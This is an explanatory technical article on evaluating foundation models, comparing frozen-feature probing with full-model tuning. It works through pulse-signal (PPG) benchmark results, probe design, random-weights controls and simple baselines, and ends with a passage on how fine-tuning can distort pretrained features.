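# Frozen Features and Full-Model Tuning: Measuring a Foundation Model's Feature Quality, Tuning Gain and Transferability

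## Frozen and fully tuned models: the comparison and a worked study

A foundation model is a neural network that its developers train once on a large and varied dataset so that others can reuse it for many tasks. This first round of training, called pretraining, usually needs no human labels. The developers may hide parts of each input and train the network to fill them in, or cut a sequence short and train the network to predict what comes next. Pretraining produces a set of weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how the network responds to an input.

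Someone with a specific task, such as spotting an irregular heartbeat in recordings from a watch, can then either leave the pretrained network's weights alone and train only a small predictor on its outputs, or train every weight on their own data. Training every weight takes more computation and often works better, but the improvement varies widely between models, and the model that does best with one method may not do best with the other. A single score per model can't show these differences, so researchers need separate measures of what each method contributes.

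The backbone is the pretrained part of the network, which turns an input into features. Features, also called embeddings or representations, are a list of numbers that represents the input. The head is a small predictor that turns features into an answer. For example, suppose a network reads a 30-second pulse recording in one-second pieces, and its backbone turns each piece into 512 numbers. Averaging over the 30 pieces gives 512 numbers for the whole recording. A simple head multiplies each by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant to predict heart rate. This head has 513 adjustable numbers, while the backbone may have hundreds of millions.

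### Training the head or training everything

The backbone is a function f with weights θ, and the head is a function h with weights φ. The prediction for an input x is h(f(x; θ); φ). The frozen and fully tuned models both start with pretrained values for θ and random values for φ.

In head-only tuning, each training step sends a batch of labelled examples through the backbone and then the head, and compares the predictions with the labels. The training program then computes gradients only for the head's weights, φ. These gradients give the direction in which each weight should move to reduce the error. The backbone stays frozen at its pretrained values. When the head is a single linear layer, this procedure is called linear probing.

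A frozen backbone produces the same features for a given recording at every training step, so one pass can compute them all, and the head can then be trained on the saved features. Some developers release only the saved features. AlphaEarth Foundations, a model of the Earth's surface, comes as 64 precomputed numbers per place and year, with no backbone to tune. *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven pretrained models on satellite images of airports, power plants and other infrastructure, and could therefore train only a head on AlphaEarth's features.

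Full-model tuning begins with the same pass through backbone and head, but the gradients then run back through the head into every layer of the backbone, and training changes both φ and θ. The features of a recording now change at each step, so saved features can't be reused and every pass over the data has to run the whole network forwards and backwards. Full-model tuning also needs more memory, because AdamW, the training algorithm that Guthrie and colleagues used, keeps a gradient and two running averages for each weight it trains. Each trained weight therefore takes four stored numbers, compared with one for a frozen weight. For a backbone of 300 million weights, that comes to 1.2 billion numbers, or 4.8 gigabytes at four bytes each, before counting the intermediate results of the calculation.

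Full-model tuning also requires more storage after training. A hospital that wanted 51 predictions from a model of 385 million weights could store one frozen backbone and 51 small heads. With full-model tuning, it would store 51 backbones, close to 20 billion weights. Full-model tuning also has more settings to get wrong, so a poor score can come from poor settings as well as from a poor model. Guthrie and colleagues used one fixed learning rate (the size of each training step) for all their linear probes, but when they tuned the backbones, they set the learning rate, warm-up and weight decay separately for different model families.

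Frozen features are older than foundation models. Lee, Lee and Chiang (2024) recount in *FEET* that researchers widely used Word2Vec, GloVe and fastText, which assign each word a list of numbers, as fixed inputs to other models. Freezing began as a convenience, but it also provides a way to test features. If two backbones are frozen and the heads on top are alike, a difference in score has to come from the features. Guthrie and colleagues chose linear probing for this reason, and because other Earth observation benchmarks already used it. Lee and colleagues think one such test is not enough. They ask developers to report results for frozen features, tuning on a handful of labelled examples and full-model tuning side by side, along with each result's difference from the frozen score.

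### Four cells and three measures

The design crosses two choices, whether the backbone was pretrained and whether it is frozen. Everything that follows relies on this design.

| | Backbone frozen, head trained | Backbone and head trained |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights | Head-only tuning | Full-model tuning |
| Random weights | Random-weights control | Training from scratch |

The random-weights control measures what the same architecture achieves without any pretraining. An untrained network still transforms its input, and a head can sometimes use the result, so a frozen score means little without this baseline.

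Feature quality is performance under head-only tuning, averaged over tasks, with the random-weights control as a floor. It matters to someone who can train only a head, either because they lack computing power or because the developer released only features. Tuning gain is the improvement of full-model tuning over head-only tuning for the same pretrained model. It matters to someone who already has a model and is deciding whether to tune the backbone. Pretraining gain is the improvement of a pretrained model over the same architecture started from random weights, with both tuned in full or both frozen. It matters to someone deciding whether to use a foundation model at all.

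Results from Guthrie and colleagues show why one cell is not enough, since comparing only the frozen model with a network trained from scratch would make pretraining look like wasted effort. They score models by macro F1, the average over classes of F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of a model's positive calls that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases it finds. DINOv3, an image model pretrained on 1.7 billion pictures from the web, reached a macro F1 of 0.376 with its backbone frozen. ResNet-18, a much smaller network that the team trained from scratch, reached 0.392. Full-model tuning raised DINOv3 to 0.579, a tuning gain of 0.203, which put it 0.187 above ResNet-18.

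That lead of 0.187, however, combines the benefit of pretraining with the benefit of a bigger network. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, while the pretrained backbones in the benchmark have 86 to 300 million. Guthrie and colleagues point out this limitation, but they kept the comparison to show whether, in practice, a foundation model is worth running in place of a simple one. To isolate the effect of pretraining, the two networks must share an architecture.

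### The running example: foundation models for pulse signals

Photoplethysmography (PPG) is the optical method that smartwatches and hospital finger clips use to measure pulse. The device shines light into the skin and records how much comes back. Blood absorbs some of the light, so the signal rises and falls with each heartbeat. This makes heart rate easy to read from the signal. Blood pressure is harder to recover, and it is an open question whether a short recording contains useful information about quantities such as blood potassium.

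*Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment* (Kataria, Wu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) examines whether a foundation model for PPG needs to be pretrained on PPG, as a "specialist", or whether pretraining on time series of all kinds, as a "generalist", is enough. The benchmark is useful well beyond that question because it reports scores for each task with both frozen and fully tuned backbones, so readers can recompute the summary measures and see how the task scores produce them.

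The first of the study's two stages compares eight foundation models with eight traditional methods on 23 evaluations, 6 of them classification (choosing a category) and 17 regression (estimating a number). Four of the foundation models are generalists (Chronos-2, TimesFM, Moirai-2 and MOMENT) and four are specialists (PaPaGei, PulsePPG and two sizes of GPT-PPG). Kataria and colleagues train the traditional methods from scratch on each task. Six of these methods, including ridge regression and random forests, use 37 hand-designed descriptors of the waveform, such as the average time between beats. The other two are small neural networks that read the raw signal. For each task, they pick the traditional method that performs best on validation data and report its test result. They report this stage only under full-model tuning, so it cannot show how much of a foundation model's score its frozen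 features could have achieved without tuning.

The second stage covers fewer model families but more tasks, and runs every combination of model and task both with the backbone frozen and with it tuned.

| Family | Pretraining data | Pretraining task | Sizes (millions of weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENT | Public time series from many fields | Fill in hidden stretches | 40, 125, 385 |
| Chronos-2 | Public and synthetic time series | Forecast a range of future values | 28, 120 |
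| GPT-PPG | Hospital PPG | Predict the next second of signal | 19, 85, 345 |
| MOMENT-PPG | The same hospital PPG | Fill in hidden stretches | 40, 125, 385 |

That makes 11 configurations, each being one family at one size. With 51 evaluations and two tuning strategies, the second stage yields 1,122 scores. The most informative comparison is between MOMENT and MOMENT-PPG, which differ only in pretraining data. Kataria and colleagues trained MOMENT-PPG themselves, using MOMENT's architecture and recipe but on PPG. GPT-PPG and MOMENT-PPG share their data but differ in design. Comparisons between other families change several things at once, so a lead there cannot be attributed to pretraining data alone.

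Six of the 51 evaluations are classification tasks. Two detect atrial fibrillation (AF), a common irregular heart rhythm, one using a Stanford dataset and the other using data from Simband, a Samsung research watch. Two concern mental stress or workload. One distinguishes sitting, walking and running, and one identifies which of 35 people a recording came from. The other 45 evaluations are regression tasks: 27 cover vital signs and blood pressure, and 18 cover laboratory values, cholesterol, and heart measurements that normally require an electrocardiogram or an ultrasound scan.

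The suite is unbalanced in ways that matter later. Blood pressure accounts for 14 of the 45 regression evaluations, because seven datasets each contribute an upper and a lower reading. Thirteen others use patients from the hospital collection on which the specialist models, GPT-PPG and MOMENT-PPG, were pretrained. Dataset sizes range from less than half an hour of signal in one blood-pressure dataset to 6,500 hours in the largest hospital ones.

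### Scores and splits

Kataria and colleagues score the AF and mental-state tasks by F1 and the activity and identification tasks by accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. The two measures can differ sharply. Simband has 348 recordings with AF and 509 without. A program that always answered "no AF" would be right 59% of the time, but its F1 for AF would be zero because it would never find a case. One that always answered "AF" would have perfect recall and 41% precision, which gives an F1 of 58%, so an F1 in the high fifties on this dataset is no evidence of skill.

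Regression tasks are scored by mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the estimate and the true value, so lower is better. MAE has the same unit as its target, such as beats per minute for heart rate or milliequivalents per litre for potassium. Errors in different units can't be meaningfully averaged, so the authors rescale errors within each task before combining tasks.

Two recordings from one person resemble each other, so a model trained on the first may do well on the second by recognising the person. Kataria and colleagues therefore keep test participants out of training. In larger datasets without a ready-made split, they divide participants at random in the ratio 4:1:1 between training, validation (for choosing which saved version of a model to keep) and test. In datasets with fewer than 30 participants, they test on one person at a time, train on the others and average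 the results over all rounds. Identification is an unavoidable exception, because a model can only identify people whose recordings were in its training data.

The study fills three of the four cells. The second stage supplies both cells for pretrained weights, and a separate experiment supplies the frozen random-weights control for MOMENT and Chronos-2. But Kataria and colleagues don't report training any of these architectures in full from random weights on a health task. The closest substitutes, the two small neural networks in the traditional pool, have different architectures. The benchmark can therefore show what pretraining adds to frozen features, but not what it adds after full tuning.

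### Seven axes

To summarise the second stage, the authors compute seven numbers for each family, separately for classification and regression.

- Win score is the number of evaluations on which the family has the best mean result under full-model tuning, with ties split.
- Average performance is the mean score over tasks, sizes and both tuning strategies, so half of what goes into it comes from frozen backbones.
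- Feature quality is the same mean over the head-only results alone.
- Tuning gain is the average relative improvement of full-model over head-only tuning, matched by task and model size.
- Variance is the spread of a family's scores across tasks, sizes and tuning strategies.
- Transferability is performance on datasets that played no part in training the head or tuning the backbone.
- Scalability is the slope of performance against the logarithm of the number of weights.

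All seven are single figures without confidence intervals, so readers need the task-level scores to judge whether a lead on any of them is more than noise.

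## Feature quality: what a frozen model's score measures

Kataria and colleagues compute a model family's feature quality for classification by averaging its head-only scores over every combination of task and model size. MOMENT's 18 scores average 70.37%, and Chronos-2's 12 average 61.63%.

For regression, the team first rescales each error within its task:

z = (log MAE − μ) / σ

For each task, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of log MAE over 22 results, two for each of the 11 configurations, one with the backbone frozen (head-only) and one with it tuned. A family's feature quality is the mean z of its head-only results, and lower is better. MOMENT-PPG scores −0.22, Chronos-2 −0.12, GPT-PPG 0.28 and MOMENT 0.53. These scores are relative to the pool, so adding a twelfth configuration or tuning one of the backbones differently would change every family's score even if the frozen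 features stayed the same.

Both versions of the measure also depend on the head. In a large dataset of cuff blood-pressure readings, a trained head on MOMENT's frozen features predicted diastolic pressure, the lower reading, with an error of 21.5 to 22.7 mmHg, depending on the model's size. In a separate test, Kataria and colleagues replaced the head with an average of the pressures from the five training recordings with the most similar features. MOMENT's error fell to 13.65 mmHg without any change to the backbone, and Chronos-2's fell from just over 14 mmHg to 10.71.

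Sometimes the head's training fails. On a smartphone dataset, the trained head on MOMENT predicts systolic pressure (the upper reading) with an error of 42 to 48 mmHg, while the same head design on Chronos-2 has an error of 14 mmHg. An error above 40 mmHg is larger than the usual spread of blood pressure between people, so always predicting the average would probably have been more accurate.

A frozen model's score measures the backbone and the readout together. The readout is everything between the backbone's outputs and the prediction, including the choice of layer, the method for combining features from different parts of the input, any rescaling, and the predictor itself.

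### Four readouts

The k-nearest-neighbours method (kNN) stores the features of the labelled training examples and requires no training of its own. For a new input, it finds the k examples with the closest features and predicts their most common label or average value. The blood-pressure test above used k = 5 and cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two feature vectors and ignores their magnitudes.

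In kNN, every feature counts towards the distance, so large variations unrelated to the task can outweigh small ones that matter. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in models pretrained by masked image modelling, which hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in. Some of the main directions of variation in these models' patch features track a patch's horizontal or vertical position in the image. They respond in nearly the same way to photographs and synthetic noise, so they carry little information about content. Subtracting them improved kNN classification and required no training.

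A linear probe can learn to give such directions a weight near zero, so irrelevant variation affects it less. But it can't use a feature whose meaning depends on another. Suppose stress raised one feature in young people and lowered it in old people. A weighted sum of that feature and age could not detect stress in both groups.

A small nonlinear head can learn such combinations. *Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (Datta, Shatabda and Rahman, 2026) used a network with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 units on the features of DNA models. With 768 input features and a single output, this head has about 525,000 weights, compared with 769 for a linear probe, so it can also fit noise more easily.

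All three readouts usually start from one feature list per input. But a transformer, the network design behind most foundation models, produces a separate list for each piece of the input. The evaluator must either average these lists or use the features of a summary token, an extra slot that the network processes alongside the pieces.

An attentive probe learns how to combine them. Let x₁ to x_N be the features of the N pieces. The probe has M learned vectors called queries, u₁ to u_M, and each query gives every piece a weight:

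a_ji = exp(u_j · x_i) / Σ_k exp(u_j · x_k)

The weights for one query add up to 1, and pieces that match the query get more. The probe then takes the weighted average of the pieces and multiplies it by a learned matrix W_j:

y_j = W_j Σ_i a_ji x_i

The probe joins y₁ to y_M into one list and passes it to a linear classifier. Training adjusts the queries, the matrices and the classifier while the backbone stays frozen. If every query were zero, all the weights would equal 1/N and the probe would reduce to ordinary averaging followed by linear layers.

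### Why simple readouts undersell masked-image models

The formula above describes the "efficient probing" method of *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025), which compared readouts on frozen vision models from several kinds of pretraining. The test was ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Some of the accuracies, in percent, were:

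| Model and size | Pretraining task | kNN | Linear probe | Attentive probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, base | Rebuild the pixels of hidden patches | 46.1 | 67.7 | 75.6 |
| SimMIM, base | Rebuild the pixels of hidden patches | 15.1 | 51.5 | 65.1 |
| DINO, base | Give matching summaries to different crops of an image | 76.1 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| CAPI, large | Predict which cluster a hidden patch belongs to | 76.7 | 81.5 | 83.6 |
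| CLIP, large | Match images to their captions | 77.2 | 82.3 | 83.4 |
| DiT, extra large | Remove noise from images | 8.3 | 32.7 | 57.0 |

MAE and DINO make the cleanest comparison because both use the same size of vision transformer and were pretrained on ImageNet. DINO leads by 30.0 points with kNN, 9.6 points with a linear probe and 2.2 points with an attentive probe. This is probably because DINO's pretraining directly optimises a summary of the whole image, which a linear probe uses. MAE's pretraining optimises the features of individual patches without requiring a good summary, so average pooling or a summary token leaves much of what MAE has learned unused. The choice of readout can also reverse a ranking. CLIP is 0.8 points ahead of CAPI with a linear probe but 0.2 points behind with an attentive one.

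An attentive probe has more parameters than a linear probe, about 1.4 million against 0.8 million for the base models, so its extra accuracy could come from its size. This is unlikely, because a reduced version with 48 queries and a much shorter output list still reached 70.3% on MAE with just over 200,000 parameters, about a quarter as many as the linear probe. Most of the improvement came from weighting some parts of the image more than others. Replacing the equal weights of plain averaging with a single learned set raised accuracy from 66.7% to 71.7%.

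These results change how to read earlier judgments of masked-image models. In *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling*, Darcet, Baldassarre and colleagues (2025) describe MAE as a good starting point for full-model tuning but with poor frozen features, and suggest that pixels may be too low-level a target. They note that MAE needs its "huge" size to match the linear-probe score of a DINO model 25 times smaller. Part of that gap comes from the linear probe, although MAE still scores slightly below DINO with the better readout.

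Published labels for readouts also need checking. In their abstract, Darcet and colleagues attribute CAPI's 83.8% on ImageNet to linear probes, but a figure caption in the same paper describes the ImageNet readout as attentive. The caption is probably right, because in the table above CAPI scores 81.5% with a linear probe and 83.6% with an attentive one.

### Layer, pooling, scaling and penalty

Most frozen scores use the backbone's last layer, which is not always the best one. In *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them*, Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues (2025) fitted linear probes to successive layers of five pretrained vision models and one untrained network. The two tasks were judging distances in computer-generated scenes and reading house numbers. The best model and layer both depended on the task, and a middle layer sometimes beat the last.

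Using every layer at once avoids having to choose one, but it makes the head very large. A base-size vision transformer has 12 layers, each of which produces 197 lists of 768 numbers. A linear classifier that used all these numbers to distinguish 100 categories would need more than 181 million weights, and Ramtoula and colleagues had only 1,000 labelled images per task. Earlier methods averaged neighbouring patches to shrink the input, but users had to tune the amount of averaging and regularisation for each dataset. Ramtoula and colleagues instead compress the layers' features at each patch and pass the result to a small transformer, using the same settings for all 19 tasks. This kind of head contributes more to a good score than a linear probe would.

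Pooling, the step that reduces many feature lists to one, can dilute local evidence. If one piece out of 200 changes, the average moves by 1/200 of that change. Datta and colleagues measured the effect by replacing each letter of a DNA sequence in turn and recording how much the prediction changed. Averaging only the five pieces with the largest feature vectors made predictions 1.24 times as sensitive as averaging all the pieces.

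Feature scaling matters because it interacts with the rest of the readout. Multiplying one feature by ten gives it ten times the influence on a straight-line distance, which can change the nearest neighbours. A plain linear probe is unaffected, because it can make the corresponding weight ten times smaller. Most linear probes, however, include a penalty on large weights to stop them fitting noise. Ridge regression, the usual version for numerical targets, chooses the weights w and constant b that minimise

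Σ (y − w · f − b)² + α Σ w²

where f is the feature list, y is the true value and α sets the strength of the penalty. After the rescaling, the same prediction needs a weight one tenth as large, and the penalty on it drops to one hundredth. Researchers therefore usually standardise features first, subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation in the training data. They still have to choose α. If it is too small, the probe fits noise, and if it is too large, the probe ignores useful features. The best value can differ greatly between two backbones.

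### Missing information and unsuitable probes

A low frozen score can mean that the features lack the information a task needs, or that the probe can't extract it. Datta and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using five DNA models with 436,000 to 1.2 billion weights. Some of their tasks involve promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts copying a gene. Recognising a promoter depends largely on the overall make-up of the sequence. Other tasks involve splice sites, the exact points where the cell cuts the copy and joins the pieces it keeps. Recognising a splice site depends on a few letters being in the right position.

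Their best-controlled comparison uses one model, DNABERT-2, with the same data splits, average pooling and nonlinear head throughout. They compared the model with its backbone frozen to the same model adapted with LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place and trains small matrices added to them. On promoters, the frozen model scored an F1 of 94.8 and the adapted model 97.2. On a task covering all types of splice site, the scores were 49.6 and 95.3.

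The adapted model's score proves that the DNA sequence contains the answer, but not that the frozen features do, because adaptation could have taught the model about splice sites from the labelled examples. Evidence about the frozen features has to come from other frozen readouts, and here it is mixed. On Nucleotide Transformer, a model with 500 million weights, probes on single layers reached an F1 of about 0.51 to 0.53 on the splice task, with hardly any difference between middle and final layers. A nonlinear head on the summary token reached 0.687, so the features held more information than the single-layer probes recovered. The researchers picked that combination by its test score, which inflates the result somewhat, and it is still far below the 0.983 published for a tuned version.

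Changing the pooling made almost no difference on HyenaDNA, the smallest model. Average pooling scored 0.5240 and a weighted average scored 0.5243. The weighted average set each piece's weight by the length of its feature vector, so it learned nothing about the task. The size of HyenaDNA's deficit is also uncertain, because the paper reports its score on a related splice task as 0.475 in one table and about 0.73 in another. Datta and colleagues did not try a trained attentive probe, the readout that helped MAE so much, and they acknowledge that one might recover more. Their conclusion that frozen features contain some splice information that simple probes can't recover is plausible, but the amount is not yet known.

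For blood potassium, the information may be missing from the signal altogether. In the public intensive-care data used by Kataria and colleagues, kNN has an error of 0.53 milliequivalents per litre with all four families' features. Fully tuned foundation models reach 0.46 to 0.50, and a small network trained from scratch on the raw signal reaches 0.46. Splice sites became easy once the backbone could adapt, but neither a different backbone nor full training produces a comparable improvement for potassium. This suggests that a 30-second pulse recording contains little information about potassium.

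A backbone computes its features from the input alone, so in the information-theoretic sense it cannot add information about a label. Even an untrained network may preserve most of the input's information. Pretraining can only make the label easier to extract, so a frozen model's score depends partly on how complex a function the probe can learn.

### When the probe learns the task itself

A sufficiently powerful probe could solve a task from the raw signal, and its score would then be a poor measure of the features. Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict grammatical properties, such as part of speech, from the features of ELMo, a language model that represents each word differently depending on the sentence it appears in.

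The control task gives every distinct word a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can score well only by memorising which word has which tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The nonlinear probes commonly used at the time did well on both tasks, so their selectivity was low. Linear probes were more selective. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second, but probes on the second layer were much more selective.

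This test works for language because the same words occur in both the training and test data. Pulse recordings never repeat exactly, so a probe has no fixed items to memorise. The random-weights control, which keeps the real labels but randomises the backbone's weights, suits these recordings better.

### The random-weights control

Kataria and colleagues built untrained versions of MOMENT and Chronos-2, each with two or three random initialisations. They froze every network, averaged its features over the pieces of each recording and standardised the averages. They then fitted linear probes on at most 50,000 recordings each, using ridge regression for regression tasks and logistic regression for classification. They chose each probe's penalty strength by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data and tests each candidate value on it.

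They measured regression performance by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to that of always predicting the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that only matches always predicting the average scores 0. On 30 of the 45 regression tasks, no version of MOMENT scored above 0, even after further pretraining on PPG. The team therefore compared the networks on the other 15 regression tasks and the six classification tasks. The table shows each pretrained network's median advantage over the same architecture with random weights, with 95% intervals for regression.

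| Frozen network | R² difference | F1 difference |
|---|---|---|
| MOMENT, 40 million weights | +0.005 (−0.001 to +0.017) | 0.000 |
| MOMENT, 125 million weights | −0.011 (−0.017 to +0.002) | −0.012 |
| Chronos-2, 120 million weights | +0.051 (+0.024 to +0.094) | +0.110 |
| MOMENT's architecture, pretrained only on PPG | +0.067 (+0.020 to +0.194) | +0.110 |
| Chronos-2's architecture, pretrained only on PPG | +0.080 (+0.027 to +0.195) | +0.108 |

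Pretraining MOMENT on general time series made no detectable difference to its frozen features for pulse signals. This held at every layer of the 40-million-weight model and with two other ways of pooling. Chronos-2, by contrast, beat the same model with random weights on 12 of the 15 regression tasks and all six classification tasks. MOMENT's architecture clearly improves on random weights when it is pretrained on PPG, so the architecture is not what limits MOMENT. MOMENT's general-purpose weights do give further pretraining on PPG a head start, but a frozen test can't detect that benefit.

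The comparison depends on tuning the ridge penalty, α. When Kataria and colleagues fixed α at 1 and gave the probes only 500 training recordings, MOMENT appeared to beat its random version by 0.70 in R², and Chronos-2 appeared to lose to its own by 1.18. Both results are wrong because an α of 1 was too weak for all four networks, and in each pair it did the most damage to the network that needed the stronger penalty. The best α was 32 for pretrained MOMENT and 100 for random MOMENT, while it was 100 for pretrained Chronos-2 and only 3 for random Chronos-2. With 5,000 recordings, the false differences shrank to 0.00 for MOMENT and −0.06 for Chronos-2, which still hid Chronos-2's real advantage. Reducing the number of features and using a regularised nonlinear probe, which also guard against fitting noise, gave results that agreed with those of the tuned ridge probe.

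The control seems to conflict with the main benchmark, where MOMENT has the highest classification feature quality of the four families, 70.37%, and Chronos-2 has the lowest. But the benchmark trains a head of the same design on every model, while the control fits tuned linear probes. The benchmark's average also includes a 385-million-weight MOMENT model that the control leaves out, and this model has the best frozen score on three of the six tasks.

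Even so, both results can be true. Feature quality measures how well a head can do with a network's outputs, whatever the reason, and an untrained MOMENT may already produce outputs that suit these tasks. MOMENT's lead over Chronos-2 comes entirely from identifying people from their pulse, where its frozen accuracy is 81% to 90% and Chronos-2's is 31% to 33%. Without that task, MOMENT averages 67.49% and Chronos-2 averages 67.54%.

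The 70.37% is therefore no evidence that general-purpose pretraining gave MOMENT useful knowledge of pulse signals. The score is still useful to someone who just needs a frozen feature extractor for similar tasks, provided they use a similar head. Judging whether the pretraining was worthwhile requires comparing the score with that of the same network with random weights. The direct test would be to evaluate untrained MOMENT networks of all three sizes using the benchmark's own head.

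The benchmark and the control also give different results for pretraining on PPG. At 40 million weights, the benchmark's mean frozen classification score is 68.9% for MOMENT and 66.8% for MOMENT-PPG, so PPG pretraining looks slightly harmful. In the control, PPG pretraining improves the median F1 by 0.110 over random weights, while general pretraining gives no improvement. Some of the difference may arise because the two PPG-pretrained models learned from different collections, but the change of readout is an obvious possible cause.

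Success at the pretraining task can't replace any of these tests. Kataria and colleagues pretrained four network designs, each with 85 million weights, to fill in hidden stretches of PPG. A standard transformer rebuilt the signal about as accurately as the three alternatives, yet each alternative had better frozen features on 11 to 14 of 16 tasks. One alternative, a recurrent network, rebuilt the signal less accurately than the transformer but still had better features on 13 tasks. The team argues that one heartbeat looks much like the next, so a transformer can fill a gap by copying from a neighbouring beat without learning much about the waveform.

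### Simple baselines

Comparing a pretrained model with the same architecture with random weights shows what pretraining adds. Simpler baselines show whether the pretrained model's score is good, and the simplest baseline always gives the same answer. The table compares the frozen scores of MOMENT and Chronos-2 with this baseline's scores, in percent. For the F1 tasks, the baseline always answers "AF" or always answers "stress", depending on the task. Its score is calculated from the share of such recordings in the whole dataset, so its score on the test data may differ slightly.

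| Task | Constant answer | MOMENT, three sizes | Chronos-2, two sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AF, Stanford (F1) | 47 | 55–67 | 63–67 |
| AF, Simband (F1) | 58 | 58–60 | 58–60 |
| Mental workload (F1) | 67 | 63–73 | 60–64 |
| Mental stress (F1) | 70 | 71–73 | 69–72 |
| Activity (accuracy) | 33 | 76–82 | 81–82 |
| Identification (accuracy) | 3 | 81–90 | 31–33 |

On Simband, mental workload and mental stress, the frozen models do little or no better than a constant answer. Constant answers average about 46% over all six tasks, so a feature quality of 70% is only about 24 points above that baseline.

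Hand-designed descriptors are a natural comparison for frozen features because both turn a recording into a fixed list of numbers for a small predictor. On Simband, logistic regression on the 37 descriptors that Kataria and colleagues computed reached an F1 of 68.2%. The best of the 11 frozen configurations reached 64.9%, but each score has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so it is uncertain which approach is better. On identification, a random forest with the same descriptors scored 77.1%, below frozen MOMENT but far above frozen Chronos-2.

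For heart rate during daily activities, the best traditional method in the pool had an error of 24.25 beats per minute, while frozen MOMENT had an error of 10.6 to 13.2. An untrained rule, which finds the beats and divides 60 by the median number of seconds between them, had an error of 16.80, lower than both the best traditional method and frozen Chronos-2 (17.6 to 17.9). On a laboratory dataset, the same rule's error was twice that of frozen Chronos-2, so a fair test needs more than one simple baseline.

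As another baseline for laboratory values and heart measurements, Kataria and colleagues used the patient's previous result unchanged as the prediction. They compared this baseline with each model family's best performance at any size, frozen or tuned. The baseline was more accurate in 12 of 13 comparisons, often by a wide margin. For sodium in the hospital collection, its error was 1.66 milliequivalents per litre, and the best foundation model's was 3.59. The exception was glucose in the public intensive-care data.

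Some of these margins look implausibly large. For the mass of the heart's left ventricle, the previous value was off by 0.48 grams on average, while the models were off by about 30 grams. Ultrasound measurements rarely repeat that closely, so some of the "previous" values may be second records of the same examination.

Carrying the last lactate value forward should fail when a patient's condition changes, and a pulse model could be useful then. For patients whose lactate had just returned to normal, the previous value was off by 1.94 millimoles per litre, while a fully tuned GPT-PPG was off by 0.53. But for patients whose lactate had just become abnormal, GPT-PPG was off by 1.96, hardly better than the previous value's 2.12. Over all patients, its error was 0.61 when lactate was normal and 2.65 when it was not. A program that gave every patient a normal lactate value would show the same pattern,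 so GPT-PPG's accuracy with recovering patients is weak evidence that it had detected their recovery.

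## Full-model tuning: what it changes and when it helps

Tuning DNABERT-2's backbone nearly doubled its F1 on splice sites. Improvements like this are the main reason to tune a backbone, but tuning also lets a small labelled dataset overwrite features that pretraining learned from a much larger one. Whether tuning helps overall depends on how similar the test data are to the training data, how quickly the head and backbone learn relative to each other, and how carefully the developer chooses the settings.

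### How tuning can distort features

Full-model tuning is usually more accurate than a frozen backbone on test data that resemble the training data. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed that full-model tuning can do worse than a frozen backbone on data that differ from the training data. They traced the problem to a mechanism that also occurs in a very simple network, and proved results about it there.

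In this network, the backbone is a matrix B that turns an input x into k features, and the head is a list of k weights, v. The prediction is v · Bx. For a training example with true value y, let e = y − v · Bx be the error. Training on the squared error then changes the weights in these proportions:

change in v ∝ e Bx

change in B ∝ e v xᵀ

The change in B grows with the error, and a randomly initialised head makes large errors, so the backbone receives its largest updates while the head is still close to random. B also changes only along the training inputs. If a direction u is perpendicular to all of them, then xᵀu = 0 for every training input x, and Bu never changes. Tuning therefore alters the features of inputs that resemble the training data and leaves other inputs' features as they were, but the same head is applied to both.

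A small example shows the damage. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, (x₁, x₂), and the true value is their sum. Pretraining has found the perfect single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The head multiplies this feature by a single number v, and the correct v is 1. The only training input is (1, 0), with true value 1.

During tuning, b₂ never changes because x₂ is always zero. The updates to v and b₁ are linked: v² and b₁² always change by the same amount, so v² − b₁² keeps its starting value. Training ends when v × b₁ = 1. These two conditions determine the result:

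| Head before tuning | Head after | b₁ after | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The true value is 1 for both inputs. All three models fit the training input perfectly, but only the one whose head was correct before tuning also predicts (0, 1) correctly. Training the head alone would have given the correct value, since the frozen feature was already perfect.

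Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for networks with more input dimensions than the training data span. If L is the mean squared error on new data, then at every moment during tuning

√L ≥ √σ × [ (cos θ / √k) × min(φ, φ² / ‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

Here w is the true rule, σ is the smallest amount by which the new data vary in any direction, and ε is the error in the pretrained features. The term cos θ measures how far the pretrained features extend outside the span of the training data, and φ measures how far the head's starting weights are from the right ones. Because the bound holds throughout training, stopping early can't avoid it. But the bound is informative only when ε is small. With poor features, its right-hand side is negative, and tuning may well be the better choice. The team also proves that when the features are imperfect, tuning beats linear probing on data like the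 training data, because no head can fit those data using the frozen features.

### The ten-dataset test

Kumar and colleagues then compared the methods on real image models, mostly ResNet-50 networks and a CLIP vision transformer. They trained on six datasets and tested on ten others that differed in some way. For example, they trained one model on sketches and tested it on photographs and paintings, and trained another on satellite images of North America and tested it on images of Africa and Europe. They chose each method's settings using validation data from the training distribution.

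| Method | Accuracy on similar data (average of 6) | Accuracy on shifted data (average of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full-model tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then full-model tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

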